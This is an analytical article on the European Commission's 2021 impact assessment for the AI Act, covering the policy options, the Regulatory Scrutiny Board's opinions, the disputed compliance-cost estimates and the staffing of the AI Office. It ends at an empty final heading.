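# The impact assessment behind the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

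## The five options and the Commission's choice

Before the European Commission proposes a major EU law, its staff prepare an impact assessment, which describes the problem, compares several ways of dealing with it (including doing nothing) and estimates what each would cost and achieve. Officials at DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, wrote the *Impact Assessment* (2021) on artificial intelligence, numbered SWD(2021) 84. The Commission published it on 21 April 2021 with the first draft of the AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The cost figures came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared and the Commission published.

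The work began in 2018 with a group of 52 experts, whose ethics guidelines supplied most of the requirements in the later proposal. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document that suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and invited comments. On 23 July 2020 it published an inception impact assessment, a short outline of the options officials intended to study, for public feedback. *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (Agence Europe, 2020) reported four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for every application. The options changed before the final text, partly because the Commission's internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, told officials to rewrite them and only then issued a positive second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements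 for artificial intelligence*.

The European Commission named six problems. AI can endanger people's safety, and its use can breach their fundamental rights. Authorities lack the powers and resources to check AI systems against existing law, and firms often cannot tell how that law applies to them. Mistrust of AI slows its adoption. Member states may each pass their own rules and split the single market. The Commission set four objectives to address these problems: systems that are safe and respect rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement, and a single market for trustworthy AI.

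The evidence for the six problems is uneven. The Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence for harms" was scarce, and attributed this to missing data and a lack of monitoring. The split in the single market was mostly a forecast. Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, while Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were still considering whether they needed binding laws.

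In the options, a provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a user operates it (the adopted Act says "deployer"). If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the user. A high-risk system must meet binding requirements because its intended use could seriously harm safety or fundamental rights. Conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a system meets those requirements. Either the provider carries it out through internal checks, or an outside organisation called a notified body does.

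### What each option would require

The baseline was a future with no AI-specific law. The EU would continue reviewing its machinery and product safety directives, the planned Digital Services Act would cover online platforms, and firms would keep writing ethics codes that regulators could not enforce. The Commission thought market forecasts for this future ignored the chance of a backlash. In March 2020, for example, one forecaster predicted that facial recognition would grow 14.5% a year. By June, IBM had stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to police.

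Recruitment software, which the Commission often used as an example, is useful for comparing the options. Even without a new law, EU equality directives forbid employers to discriminate, whatever tool they use. But a rejected applicant probably does not know that software was involved and would struggle to prove what it did. The software's developer has no specific duty to document how it ranks applicants.

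**Option 1** was a voluntary EU label. A provider that wanted it would have to meet five requirements: data quality, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. The provider would assess its own compliance, and a national authority would then check the claim, keep monitoring the product and punish false claims with fines or suspension of the label. Users would have no duties. A firm with biased recruitment software could decline the label and keep selling the software.

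**Option 2** was a series of separate acts, each for one sector or use. For AI inside products, the Commission listed 19 existing safety laws that might need amending, covering products from toys to aircraft. For AI that mainly affects people's rights, each risky use would need a new act or a change to an existing sectoral one. Definitions of AI and the duties on providers and users could differ from act to act, and each act would name the authority that enforced it. Job applicants, for example, would gain no new protection until the EU passed a law on hiring tools. The Commission cited a New York City Council proposal as an example of such a law.

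**Option 3** was a single act for all sectors, with most of its duties confined to high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside assessment, or if its use appeared on a list. To draw up the list, the Commission assembled a pool of uses, starting with 132 from a draft technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It then screened the pool against ten criteria, including the severity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, whether they could opt out and whether the result could be reversed.

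Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet the same five requirements as under the label, run a quality management system (documented procedures for keeping products compliant) and complete a conformity assessment. Users would have to oversee the system, monitor it and keep minimal records. National authorities could inspect products already on the market, demand source code, order withdrawals and impose fines. Other systems would face very few obligations. People would have a right to know that they were talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes would need a label. The option also included regulatory sandboxes, in which firms could test new systems under an authority's supervision.

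Recruitment software was on the list, so its provider would have to document the product, test it and enter it in a public EU database, and the employer would have to keep a human in charge of its use. The provider would also carry out its own conformity assessment. The Commission planned new assessments by outside bodies only for remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. AI safety components would go through the outside checks that already applied to the products containing them. The Commission acknowledged that third-party assessment would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal checks. It still preferred internal checks for most rights-related systems, arguing that the sector was innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up.

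**Option 3+** kept everything in Option 3 and added voluntary codes of conduct for systems not on the high-risk list. Industry associations would write the codes. The Commission would neither approve nor enforce them, though falsely claiming to follow one would count as an unfair commercial practice. Software that ranks applicants would face the same rules as under Option 3. A program that only schedules interviews would probably fall outside the list, and its maker could sign up to a code.

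**Option 4** applied the duties of option 3 to every AI system, whatever its risk. The interview scheduler would have to meet the same requirements as the ranking software. Options 3, 3+ and 4 therefore impose the same duties on the ranking software and differ only in how they apply to the rest of the market.

Every option except the label would also ban AI that manipulates people in ways likely to harm them, ban general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, and restrict remote biometric identification in public places.

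The assessment has a section headed "Options discarded at an early stage", but it opens with the statement that officials discarded none. What they discarded were variants within the options, and several of these mattered a good deal:

- **A complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places.** The Commission wanted to leave room for narrow security uses, such as an imminent terrorist threat.
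- **Bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control or benefit decisions.** It expected the new requirements to make these uses safe enough, and thought some of them could be beneficial.
- **Classification by the provider.** Each firm would have judged for itself, using criteria in the law, whether its system was high-risk. This could have caught uses that the list missed, but the Commission expected more uncertainty and higher costs for firms.
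- **A separate fundamental rights impact assessment.** The EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency was among those recommending one. The Commission considered it unnecessary because users would normally have to do a data protection impact assessment anyway.

### The case for option 3+

The European Commission argued that binding duties should apply only where violations are likely and serious, because this would keep costs low and prices would not hold back adoption. Enforceable rules would give people a reason to trust AI, which would raise demand, and firms would invest more because they would know what the law required. Member states that had agreed on a common list of high-risk uses would have little reason to legislate alone. Any such list sorts systems into two groups, although risk is a matter of degree. The codes of conduct address this by giving firms whose systems fall just short of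 high-risk an incentive to do more than the law requires.

The Commission accepted that this could lead to some loss of business. It gave the hypothetical example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its provider did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. In such a case, it wrote, non-discrimination "prevails over the loss of economic activity".

It then judged each option on effectiveness (for each of the four objectives), efficiency, coherence with other EU policy, and proportionality. The table shows the results, with effectiveness measured against the baseline.

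| Criterion | 1: label | 2: sectoral acts | 3: high-risk act | 3+: high-risk act and codes | 4: all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | no better | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Legal certainty | no better | partly better | better | better | better |
| Enforcement | no better | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Single market | partly better | partly better | better | much better | better |
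| Efficiency | cost-effective | assumed cost-effective | cost-effective | cost-effective | not cost-effective |
| Coherence | partial | partial | full | full | full |
| Proportionality | proportionate | proportionate | proportionate | proportionate | disproportionate |

On effectiveness alone, option 4 scores slightly better than option 3+, which the Commission chose. It scores higher on two objectives, the same on one and lower on one, but it does worse on cost and proportionality. Option 3+ scores higher than option 3 on only one criterion, the single market.

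### How well the comparison holds up

The assessment gives option 3 about thirteen pages, option 2 about five and option 1 about four. Option 4 gets one sentence and a table in which most entries read "Same as Option 3". Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since options 3+ and 4 build on option 3 and don't need to repeat its description. But the brief treatment of option 4 affects the result. The European Commission tested only a version that imposed the same duties on trivial programs as on dangerous ones, which was almost certain to fail on proportionality. It did not test a law covering all AI with duties that rise in steps. It knew of a similar proposal, because elsewhere in the assessment it described the German Data Ethics Commission's five-level scheme, which runs from no regulation to a complete ban.

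The Commission called the costs of option 2 "impossible to estimate", since they would depend on acts that nobody had drafted, and entered "n/a" in the cost comparison. Option 2 still passed on efficiency, because the Commission assumed that legislators would impose significant costs only where the benefits justified them. The Commission rejected option 2 because it would cover too few systems and because its rules might conflict.

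The Commission conceded that rules tailored to each use would probably limit risks better, in the cases they covered, than a horizontal act. It also expected each sectoral act to cover a much smaller share of AI than the high-risk list would. This suggests a lower total cost, although stricter rules could have raised the cost per system. Without even a rough estimate of the total cost of sectoral rules, a reader cannot tell whether the wider coverage of option 3+ is worth its extra cost, if there is one.

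The Commission wrote some of option 2's weaknesses into its design. Officials specified that there would be no common approach across sectors and no platform for cooperation between authorities, then marked the option down for inconsistency and complicated enforcement. Sectoral acts could share a definition of AI and a coordinating body, but the assessment does not include such a variant. The preferred option is also partly sectoral, because the new requirements for cars and aircraft would take effect only as the EU amended the laws for those sectors.

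The advantage of option 3+ over option 3 depends on how many firms would adopt a code, which the Commission called uncertain. It still expected a significant gain in trust and raised the single-market rating from "better" to "much better", although uncertain take-up had counted heavily against the voluntary label. Treating the two options somewhat differently is fair, because option 3+ binds the dangerous systems whether or not anyone adopts a code, so it can hardly do worse than option 3. That supports a preference for option 3+, but only weakly supports a gap as large as the one in the table.

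The Commission also used two different baselines. In assessing fragmentation, it assumed that member states would pass their own AI laws if the EU did not, but it left those laws out when it calculated costs. It was open about the omission, which probably makes EU regulation look more expensive than it would if compared with differing national rules.

### What the consultations can support

The White Paper consultation drew 1,215 responses. Of these, 42% asked for a new regulatory framework and 33% thought that existing law could be adapted. This is good evidence that few respondents were content with the law as it stood. It is weaker evidence about which option to choose, because adapting existing law is close to option 2 and a "new framework" could mean option 3 or option 4.

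The European Commission also asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses. It reported that 42.5% of respondents agreed and 30.6% had doubts, while about a quarter took neither side. Small and medium-sized firms favoured the limit by 51% to 21%. Large businesses and research institutions mostly favoured it too, but more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. Citizens made up 35% of all respondents and 45% of those against the limit. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) similarly describes industry and public authorities as in favour, and citizens and civil society as more likely to disagree.

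These were open calls for comment, so the percentages describe only those who chose to respond. The imbalance is greater for the inception impact assessment, where 83 of the 130 respondents (64%) were companies or business associations. Neither consultation presented the final five options to the public.

The Commission also gave similar consultation results different weight. In the White Paper consultation, 50.5% of respondents found a voluntary label for lower-risk AI useful or very useful, and 34% disagreed. The Council and ministries from 14 member states had asked for such a label, and the Parliament envisaged one. The Commission instead chose codes of conduct without a label. It argued that a label would be complex, costly for small firms and easy to confuse with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. It also said the idea had received "mixed reactions" in the consultation.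 The margin in favour of the label was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for limiting binding duties to high-risk systems.

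## The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks every draft impact assessment before the commissioners decide on a proposal. According to the European Commission, the Board's members work for it full-time and act independently of the departments that make policy. The Board now has nine members: a Commission director-general as chair, four other senior officials and four outside experts. It had seven until January 2023, according to *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (Pircher, 2023).

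The Board can give a draft one of three verdicts: positive, positive with reservations, or negative. Either positive verdict allows the proposal to go ahead. After a negative one, the department has to revise its draft and submit it again. If the Board rejects the draft twice, only the vice-president for relations with the other EU institutions can put the initiative to the commissioners, who may still adopt it. The Board judges the quality of the analysis and has no say over whether the EU should legislate or what a law should aim for, so neither opinion on AI was a ruling on whether high-risk systems needed binding rules.

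DG CNECT submitted its draft on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and issued a negative opinion two days later. DG CNECT resubmitted the draft on 22 February 2021 according to the Commission, or 23 February according to the Board. The Board reviewed the new version in writing, without a meeting, and gave a positive opinion. The document containing both opinions is dated 22 March, and the Commission released it with the proposal in April.

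Negative first opinions were common. Pircher counts 19 in 2020, or 46% of the drafts the Board reviewed, and 31 in 2021, or 37%. Unqualified positive opinions were rarer, at 12% of first opinions in 2020 and 22% in 2021, according to a Commission announcement republished by IEU Monitoring. The Board rejected one draft a second time in 2020 and four in 2021. It often rejected drafts for poorly defined options and thin analysis of small firms, and it raised both problems in the AI case. The negative opinion alone is therefore weak evidence that DG CNECT's draft was worse than others that year.

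### The first opinion and the Commission's revisions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) named three significant shortcomings and added seven paragraphs of requests. Annex 1 of the published assessment lists DG CNECT's response next to each comment.

One shortcoming the Board identified was the unclear relationship between the AI Act and the separate liability rules the Commission was planning, under which people harmed by AI could claim compensation. The two laws can partly replace each other, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The Board asked the Commission to justify the division of work between them and to consider whether high compliance costs would change the best balance.

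DG CNECT rewrote the introduction and several other sections, explaining that the AI Act would reduce the risk of harm in advance and that the liability rules, due in late 2021 or early 2022, would compensate victims afterwards. This makes the division of work clear, but the reply in Annex 1 does not address the question about costs and balance. Officials could hardly have answered it in full, since they were still working out what the liability rules would contain. The European Commission also wrote that only the two laws together could fully achieve legal certainty and a single market for trustworthy AI. These are two of the four objectives on which it scored the options, so part of the expected benefit depended on rules it had not yet proposed.

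The Board also objected that the draft described the options mainly by legal form, with too little on what each would require. The draft left out some options without giving reasons. The Board asked on what basis DG CNECT had already picked four practices to ban. It wanted a justified list of high-risk systems and an explanation of how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing.

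In response, DG CNECT added a table comparing the content of all the options, another showing which variants it had chosen and which it had discarded, and a summary table for each option. It linked the five requirements to features of AI such as opacity and dependence on data. It also set out criteria for classing a use as high-risk and applied them in a new annex. The Board had asked how a list that changes over time could give firms legal certainty. Officials replied that the law would limit the Commission's power to amend the list, and that each change would need evidence, a consultation, an impact assessment and a transition period.

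Much of the detail in the published options therefore dates from the winter of 2020–21. The changes made the assessment far easier to examine, but their timing leaves some doubt about how officials reached their choices. Officials selected the four bans before they wrote the published justification. They may have chosen the high-risk uses by applying the criteria, or written the criteria to support an existing list, and Annex 1 does not show which. It records new variants within the options but no new option, although the Board had asked for a more complete set. Officials also replied to the Board on identifying risk, saying that a method focused on the severity and likelihood of harm suited systems with unpredictable behaviour, but they did not explain in that reply how to estimate likelihood for such systems.

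The Board's remaining criticism was that the assessment did not make clear how large the costs were for the kinds of AI the law would cover, or whether fixed costs, which a firm bears however few customers it has, would keep small firms out. DG CNECT reworked the cost section to compare the costs with those of other EU rules, separate one-off from running costs and estimate what firms would do without the law. The Board was also concerned that high-risk AI might develop outside Europe. DG CNECT argued that foreign suppliers would face the same rules when they sold in the EU, and that European firms that sold only elsewhere would be exempt. This is a good reason to doubt that firms would relocate. Some products might still never reach the EU market, though the Commission considered that very unlikely.

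The Board had also asked what success would look like. DG CNECT added a list of indicators, including the number of serious incidents, the share of companies using AI and the level of public trust. The list shows which direction counts as an improvement but sets no targets. For enforcement, the Commission counted fewer recalls and withdrawals as a better result, which could mislead because an authority that never ordered a dangerous product off the market would score well.

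### The remaining objection to the cost figures

The second opinion was positive, without the label "with reservations", but it still contained a serious criticism. The Board found that the report neither clearly justified its cost levels nor gave their sources. This made it hard to judge whether fixed costs would shut out small firms and newcomers. The Board told DG CNECT to explain its method and sources, say where and why it had departed from the support study, and discuss the combined effect of the costs and the support for small firms.

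DG CNECT expanded Annex 4 in response. The annex now explains the Standard Cost Model, which estimates the cost of a rule from the tasks it requires, the time they take and the hourly wage. It includes a table of standard task times adapted from German government work and uses a Eurostat wage of €32 an hour. DG CNECT acknowledged in a footnote that stakeholders thought this wage was too low. Officials also listed where they had departed from the support study, such as by leaving out the cost of robustness and accuracy, and gave a reason for each change.

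This answers most of the request about method, but a reader still cannot check the totals from the annex alone. For the data requirements, for example, officials listed six kinds of activity and gave a total of €2,763, or about 86 hours of work at €32 an hour, but did not show how the hours divide among the six. They referred readers to the support study for the breakdown. The assumed cost of developing an average AI system, €170,000, is based on three commercial websites.

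The cost table attached to the Board's second opinion came from the February draft and has the same numbers as the table in the published assessment. DG CNECT responded to the criticism by explaining its estimates, not revising them. That is reasonable if the estimates were sound. But Annex 1 records no third submission, so the Board had no chance to say whether the explanation satisfied it.

### Small firms

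To show how compliance would affect small and medium-sized firms, the European Commission compared its estimated cost of €6,000–7,000 per high-risk system with average value added, roughly what a firm earns from sales after paying its suppliers. It estimated a further €3,000–7,500 for conformity assessment, mainly where an outside body does the check. The percentages below use those figures and assume a firm releases one high-risk system in a year.

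| Firm | Average value added per year | Compliance cost as a share | Share with conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | €69,000 | 9–10% | 13–21% |
| All small and medium-sized | €174,000 | 3–4% | 5–8% |
| Large | €71.6 million | about 0.01% | 0.01–0.02% |

These sums are large for a micro firm because value added also has to cover wages. But the averages cover firms across the economy, few of which build AI. A system that costs €170,000 to develop would equal about a year's value added at the average small or medium-sized firm, and more than two years' at a micro firm. The firms that build such systems are probably larger than average, in which case the table overstates their burden. If small firms build cheaper systems, a fixed compliance cost is a larger share of each project than it would be for a €170,000 system.

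The Commission gave several reasons why the burden on small firms might be tolerable. Most small firms would have no high-risk products. Those that did would gain more than large firms from public trust, legal certainty and access to all member states under one set of rules. Large firms would also be unable to spread most of the cost across many systems, because it arises again with each new one.

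Small firms would also get free advice in regulatory sandboxes, access to public testing facilities and lower fees from notified bodies. The Commission could not put a monetary value on these measures. It accepted that advice would save little, because learning the rules is only a small part of the cost. It also accepted that testing facilities would help most in sectors where tests need expensive equipment. It concluded that the measures would reduce the costs but not completely offset them, and that some firms might stay out of certain high-risk markets.

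That admission comes from a passage DG CNECT added after the second opinion. Earlier in the same section, officials had written that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", and left that sentence in. The later passage is more credible because in it the officials weighed the help against the costs.

### Staffing the authorities

The Board had also asked for more on the costs to public authorities. The European Commission estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff, depending on the bodies it already had, or 27 to 675 across the EU. For comparison, it noted that data protection authorities usually employed 20 to 60 people in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones.

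The main text estimates 10 full-time staff at EU level, but the summary table in Annex 3 gives 5. The table attached to the Board's second opinion also gives 5, so that figure was already in the February draft. Officials may have raised the number in the text later and overlooked the annex, but they did not explain the difference.

The EU now employs many more people to work on AI. The Commission launched its AI Office in June 2024. A year later, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported that it had more than 100 experts. The Commission's own page on the office lists more than 125 staff. In 2026, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

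The total is at least 14 times the higher estimate from 2021, but that estimate was for a small secretariat to support meetings of national authorities. The AI Office also promotes AI research and enforces rules on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal did not contain. Its Regulation and Compliance unit is probably the closest match to the secretariat. It would have about 20 people if the hundred or so staff outside the safety unit were spread evenly over the other five units. On this very rough guess, the 2021 estimates were too low by a factor of two to four.

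Even the larger office may have too few people for its new tasks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, days before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's difficulty in hiring to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states.

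### Does the Board favour business?

Critics accuse the Board of giving business costs more weight than benefits to society. Pircher argues this in a study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, and LobbyControl, which campaigns for limits on lobbying. She notes that until 2021 the Commission's toolbox for impact assessments listed 15 types of economic impact, 9 social, 8 environmental and 6 on human rights. Costs are also easier to quantify than social benefits, so a reviewer who demands numbers will tend to find more fault with social legislation. Six of the nine drafts that the Board rejected twice between 2016 and 2021 concerned social or environmental law. Pircher argues that the power to reject a draft twice is in practice a veto, and she wants the Commission to abolish it.

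The figure of six in nine suggests bias, but would show it only if social and environmental drafts made up a clearly smaller share of everything the Board reviewed. Pircher also cites more favourable research, including a 2018 OECD review that treated the Board as a model of good practice. The Commission has defended the Board in general terms. Presenting its 2021 annual report, Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič called its role "indispensable" in producing laws that bring clear benefits at minimum cost, IEU Monitoring reported. He spoke before Pircher's study appeared and did not address the charge of bias.

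The AI opinions partly fit the criticism. The Board pressed DG CNECT twice about costs to small firms. DG CNECT's table of benefits had no figures, only entries such as "not quantifiable" for fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, and the Board did not ask for a better one in its second opinion. But the Board also demanded a firmer justification for the bans and more attention to minority views in the consultation. It did not ask the Commission in either opinion to weaken or narrow the duties on high-risk systems.

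## Disputes over the figures

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost came from a critic, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, where he was an analyst. The center is part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In July 2021, three months after the Commission published its proposal, Mueller wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law "will cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years". He also expected it to cut investment in AI by almost 20%. In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and said a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The total excluded effects such as slower productivity growth and entrepreneurs moving abroad.

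### Where the €31 billion comes from

Mueller took his figures from the support study, though he attributed them to the impact assessment. In that study, CEPS and its partners estimated that meeting the five requirements would add €29,277, or 17%, to the €170,000 cost of an average AI system. They divided forecasts of the European AI market by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, then multiplied that number by €29,277. *The AI Act*, by the consultants Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, reprints the results, with a high and a low estimate for each year. The high estimates for 2021 to 2025 are €2.7 billion, €3.8 billion, €5.5 billion, €7.9 billion and €11.4 billion, which add up to €31.3 billion.

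These totals cover every AI system in the EU, high-risk or not, and assume that firms would do none of the required work without the law. Mueller's figure for 2025 is a little lower than the study's, so he may not have copied the yearly totals. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the study's team, suggests that he may have multiplied the 17% by a forecast of all AI investment, which gives almost the same result.

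The study's researchers objected to both assumptions. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which they had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. Firms also already do some of the required work, such as checking that a product is accurate, and the study included a business-as-usual factor to deduct the cost of that work. A Commission official made the same two points to Tech Monitor.

The table shows the sum of the study's yearly estimates for 2021–2025 after these corrections. Each cell gives the range of estimates from the low market forecast to the high one.

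| Share of AI systems covered | No deduction | Business as usual deducted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €13.6–31.3 billion | €10.4–24.2 billion |
| 35% | €4.8–11.0 billion | €3.6–8.5 billion |
| 15% | €2.0–4.7 billion | €1.6–3.6 billion |
| 10% | €1.4–3.1 billion | €1.0–2.4 billion |
| 5% | €0.7–1.6 billion | €0.5–1.2 billion |

With 10% coverage and the deduction, the high estimate falls to €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth of Mueller's figure. Nearly all the difference comes from the share of systems covered. The deduction removes only about 23% over the five years, although it grows from 9% in 2021 to 36% in 2025.

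Mueller responded to the business-as-usual deduction by arguing that if firms already do this work, the law is unnecessary. The Commission official replied that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on the goodwill of companies. The size of the deduction also weakens Mueller's argument, because it implies that firms would leave most of the work undone without the law. But his objection does mean that if a firm would have tested its recruitment software anyway, the Commission should not count finding bias in it as a benefit of the law. The Commission put no figures on the benefits, so nobody can check whether it left such cases out.

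The corrected totals also have problems. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that the market forecasts include hardware and professional services, which have little to do with the cost of documenting or testing an AI system. All the figures in the table are therefore probably too high. The forecasts also cannot be compared with real spending in those years, because no duty on high-risk systems applied before the end of 2025.

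### How many systems are high-risk

Mueller defended his €31 billion estimate by arguing that the Commission had chosen 10% arbitrarily. He added up the value of the sectors in which the proposal listed high-risk uses, including education, finance and health, and concluded that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed. Even if 35% were right, the cost over five years would be at most €11 billion, so this argument does not justify his estimate.

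The 35% is also a poor measure of the share of AI systems that are high-risk. CEPS replied that the proposal covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but it would not cover a program that draws up a school timetable. Counting sectors can also miss high-risk systems, such as recruitment software bought by a supermarket chain, whose sector isn't on Mueller's list. It probably wrongly includes many more systems than it misses, since most AI in a bank or a hospital does something other than the listed tasks.

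The Commission itself assumed that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the evidence for that range is also weak. The support study acknowledged that the true share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition and on how firms responded. A firm might drop a product or change it so that it no longer falls on the list. Legislators might add uses to the list, as Mueller expected. *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022) repeats the 5–15% figure but cites the impact assessment for it, so it is not independent support. Under the high forecast, after deducting business-as-usual costs, each extra percentage point adds about €240 million over five years.

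In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the committees in charge of the law to commission a substitute assessment from the Parliament's impact assessment unit. He wanted it to examine the 10% figure and the cost to small firms. He repeated the 35% figure and warned that the broad definition of AI could cover basic software tools. The definition could cover them, but a basic tool would be high-risk only if someone also intended it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants.

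Voss also asked whether lawmakers should shorten the high-risk list if it covered more than 10% of systems. But the 10% figure was an assumption used to estimate costs, not a limit, and whether a hiring tool can do serious harm does not depend on how many other uses are on the list. A higher share would still matter, because the Commission defended its choice partly by arguing that binding duties would affect few systems.

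### The price of a quality management system

The €400,000 estimate for a small firm is better supported than the €31 billion estimate. The support study put the cost of setting up a quality management system, including the conformity assessment for one product, at €193,000 to €330,050, and maintenance at a further €71,400 a year. CEPS supposed that Mueller had added the €71,400 to the top of the range, which gives €401,450. That is a reasonable figure for the highest first-year cost to a firm without an existing quality management system. At the bottom of the range, the first year would cost about €264,000.

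Critics and officials both described this estimate loosely. Voss wrote that setting up the system was a one-off cost of "at least €400,000", which treats the study's maximum as a minimum and a yearly expense as a single payment. The Commission official told Tech Monitor that the figure came from an expert on medical devices who had a firm of 100 employees in mind, and that starting from scratch would be "truly exceptional". But in a passage that Voss quotes, the study said small and medium-sized firms were less likely to already have a quality management system. It warned that the initial expense might deter newcomers from developing high-risk systems.

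The Commission left this cost out of the impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures and that counting them would be "misleading". This is plausible for manufacturers of medical devices or lifts, which already have to satisfy product safety law, but much less so for developers of recruitment software, which have had no comparable duty. The Commission could have estimated the cost for each group separately. Because it counted nothing for either, its figures are too low for some of the firms most likely to struggle.

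Mueller also argued that if established companies already have quality management systems, as the Commission maintained, the requirement mainly burdens new competitors. He suggested that the Commission reimburse them. The official pointed instead to the support measures in the EU's plan for AI investment. The Commission had conceded after the Board's second opinion that such measures would not completely offset the costs.

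The critics' example of a small firm was also unrepresentative. Mueller said €400,000 would consume about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which assumes a profit margin of 10%. Voss called this the average European small or medium-sized firm, but it is closer to the largest firm that still counts as small. The impact assessment put average value added for small and medium-sized firms at €174,000 a year, so €400,000 would be more than two years' worth. Few firms of that size are likely to build a high-risk system, but the cost to one that did, and had no quality management system, would far exceed 40% of its profits.

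### Small firms and the average system

Both sides base their calculations on a system that costs €170,000, but a small firm's product may be very different. The €170,000 is an average drawn from commercial websites, one of which listed prices from $6,000 to $300,000 for custom AI. If compliance work takes the same time regardless of what the system cost, the €29,277 compliance cost is 59% of the budget for a €50,000 system and 9% for a €340,000 one. Pellegrino and colleagues add that these websites mostly list the price to a customer, which can differ greatly from what the developer spent. They think the number of data sources, the amount of training data and the number of users would predict compliance costs better, but they could not find enough information to use them.

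The result also depends on wages. Voss objected to the study's rate of €32 an hour, since AI developers and compliance staff often earn much more. The study's estimate of €29,277 per system includes about €11,000 for 343 hours of work and €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time post. Doubling both amounts would raise the total to about €53,000.

Meeri Haataja, who heads the company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, looked at costs for individual organisations in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021). They noted that the Commission's impact assessment had excluded some of the support study's cost categories, so readers should treat the two documents as separate sources. They wrote that Mueller had apparently missed this. The distinction matters particularly for small firms, because the impact assessment lists a cost of €6,000–7,000 per system,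 while the study lists €29,277.

In their 2022 article, Haataja and Bryson wanted the Commission to explain how a start-up's duties would grow if its product went from four users to 40 million while its intended purpose stayed the same. An average cannot capture this kind of change. They expected most small firms to gain little from regulatory sandboxes and more from compliance software. They also considered a requirement for unbiased data impossible to meet and preferred a duty to make a proportionate effort. This affects the cost estimate too, because no fixed number of hours would produce a dataset without bias, though the Commission's 86 hours of data work per system might be enough for a reasonable effort.

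Pellegrino and colleagues, of Intellera Consulting, tried to replace the average system with a model firm that has 150 employees, revenue of about €23 million and a research and development budget of about €3.4 million. They calculated the firm's yearly costs in four ways.

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Support study's formula applied to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| Same formula applied to research and development spending | €610,947 | 2.7% |
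| Software subscriptions, compliance work and conformity assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| Same, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The first row mainly illustrates the error of applying a formula for the whole market to one firm. It treats every euro of revenue as spending on new high-risk systems, which would mean about 136 of them in a year. The second row reduces the number of systems to about 20. But Pellegrino and colleagues counted the cost of a conformity assessment, €16,800, only once. If each of the 20 systems needed its own assessment, the total would be about €935,000.

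Their preferred estimate of €301,200 consists of €146,400 in software fees, including €71,400 for quality management, about €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for conformity assessment. The compliance work is set at 4% of research spending, the midpoint of an assumed range of 2–6%, and using the whole range gives a total of about €232,000 to €370,000. They left out the one-off setup cost. For a firm without a quality management system, adding the study's estimate of that cost would bring the first year to roughly half a million euros or more. The model firm is also far larger than most small and medium-sized firms, so the 1.3% figure is a poor guide to the costs of a company with ten employees.

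Pellegrino and colleagues tested the approach with several small AI providers, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that compliance costs rise in line with revenue or research spending. They do not name a funder for their report. In *The AI Act*, a guest post for an association of small digital firms, Pellegrino describes Intellera as a buyout of PwC Italy's public-sector business and lists DG CNECT, the department that wrote the impact assessment, among the EU bodies Intellera has worked with. This connection makes the report's funding relevant, but it is not evidence that DG CNECT paid for it.

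### Costs outside the 2021 estimates

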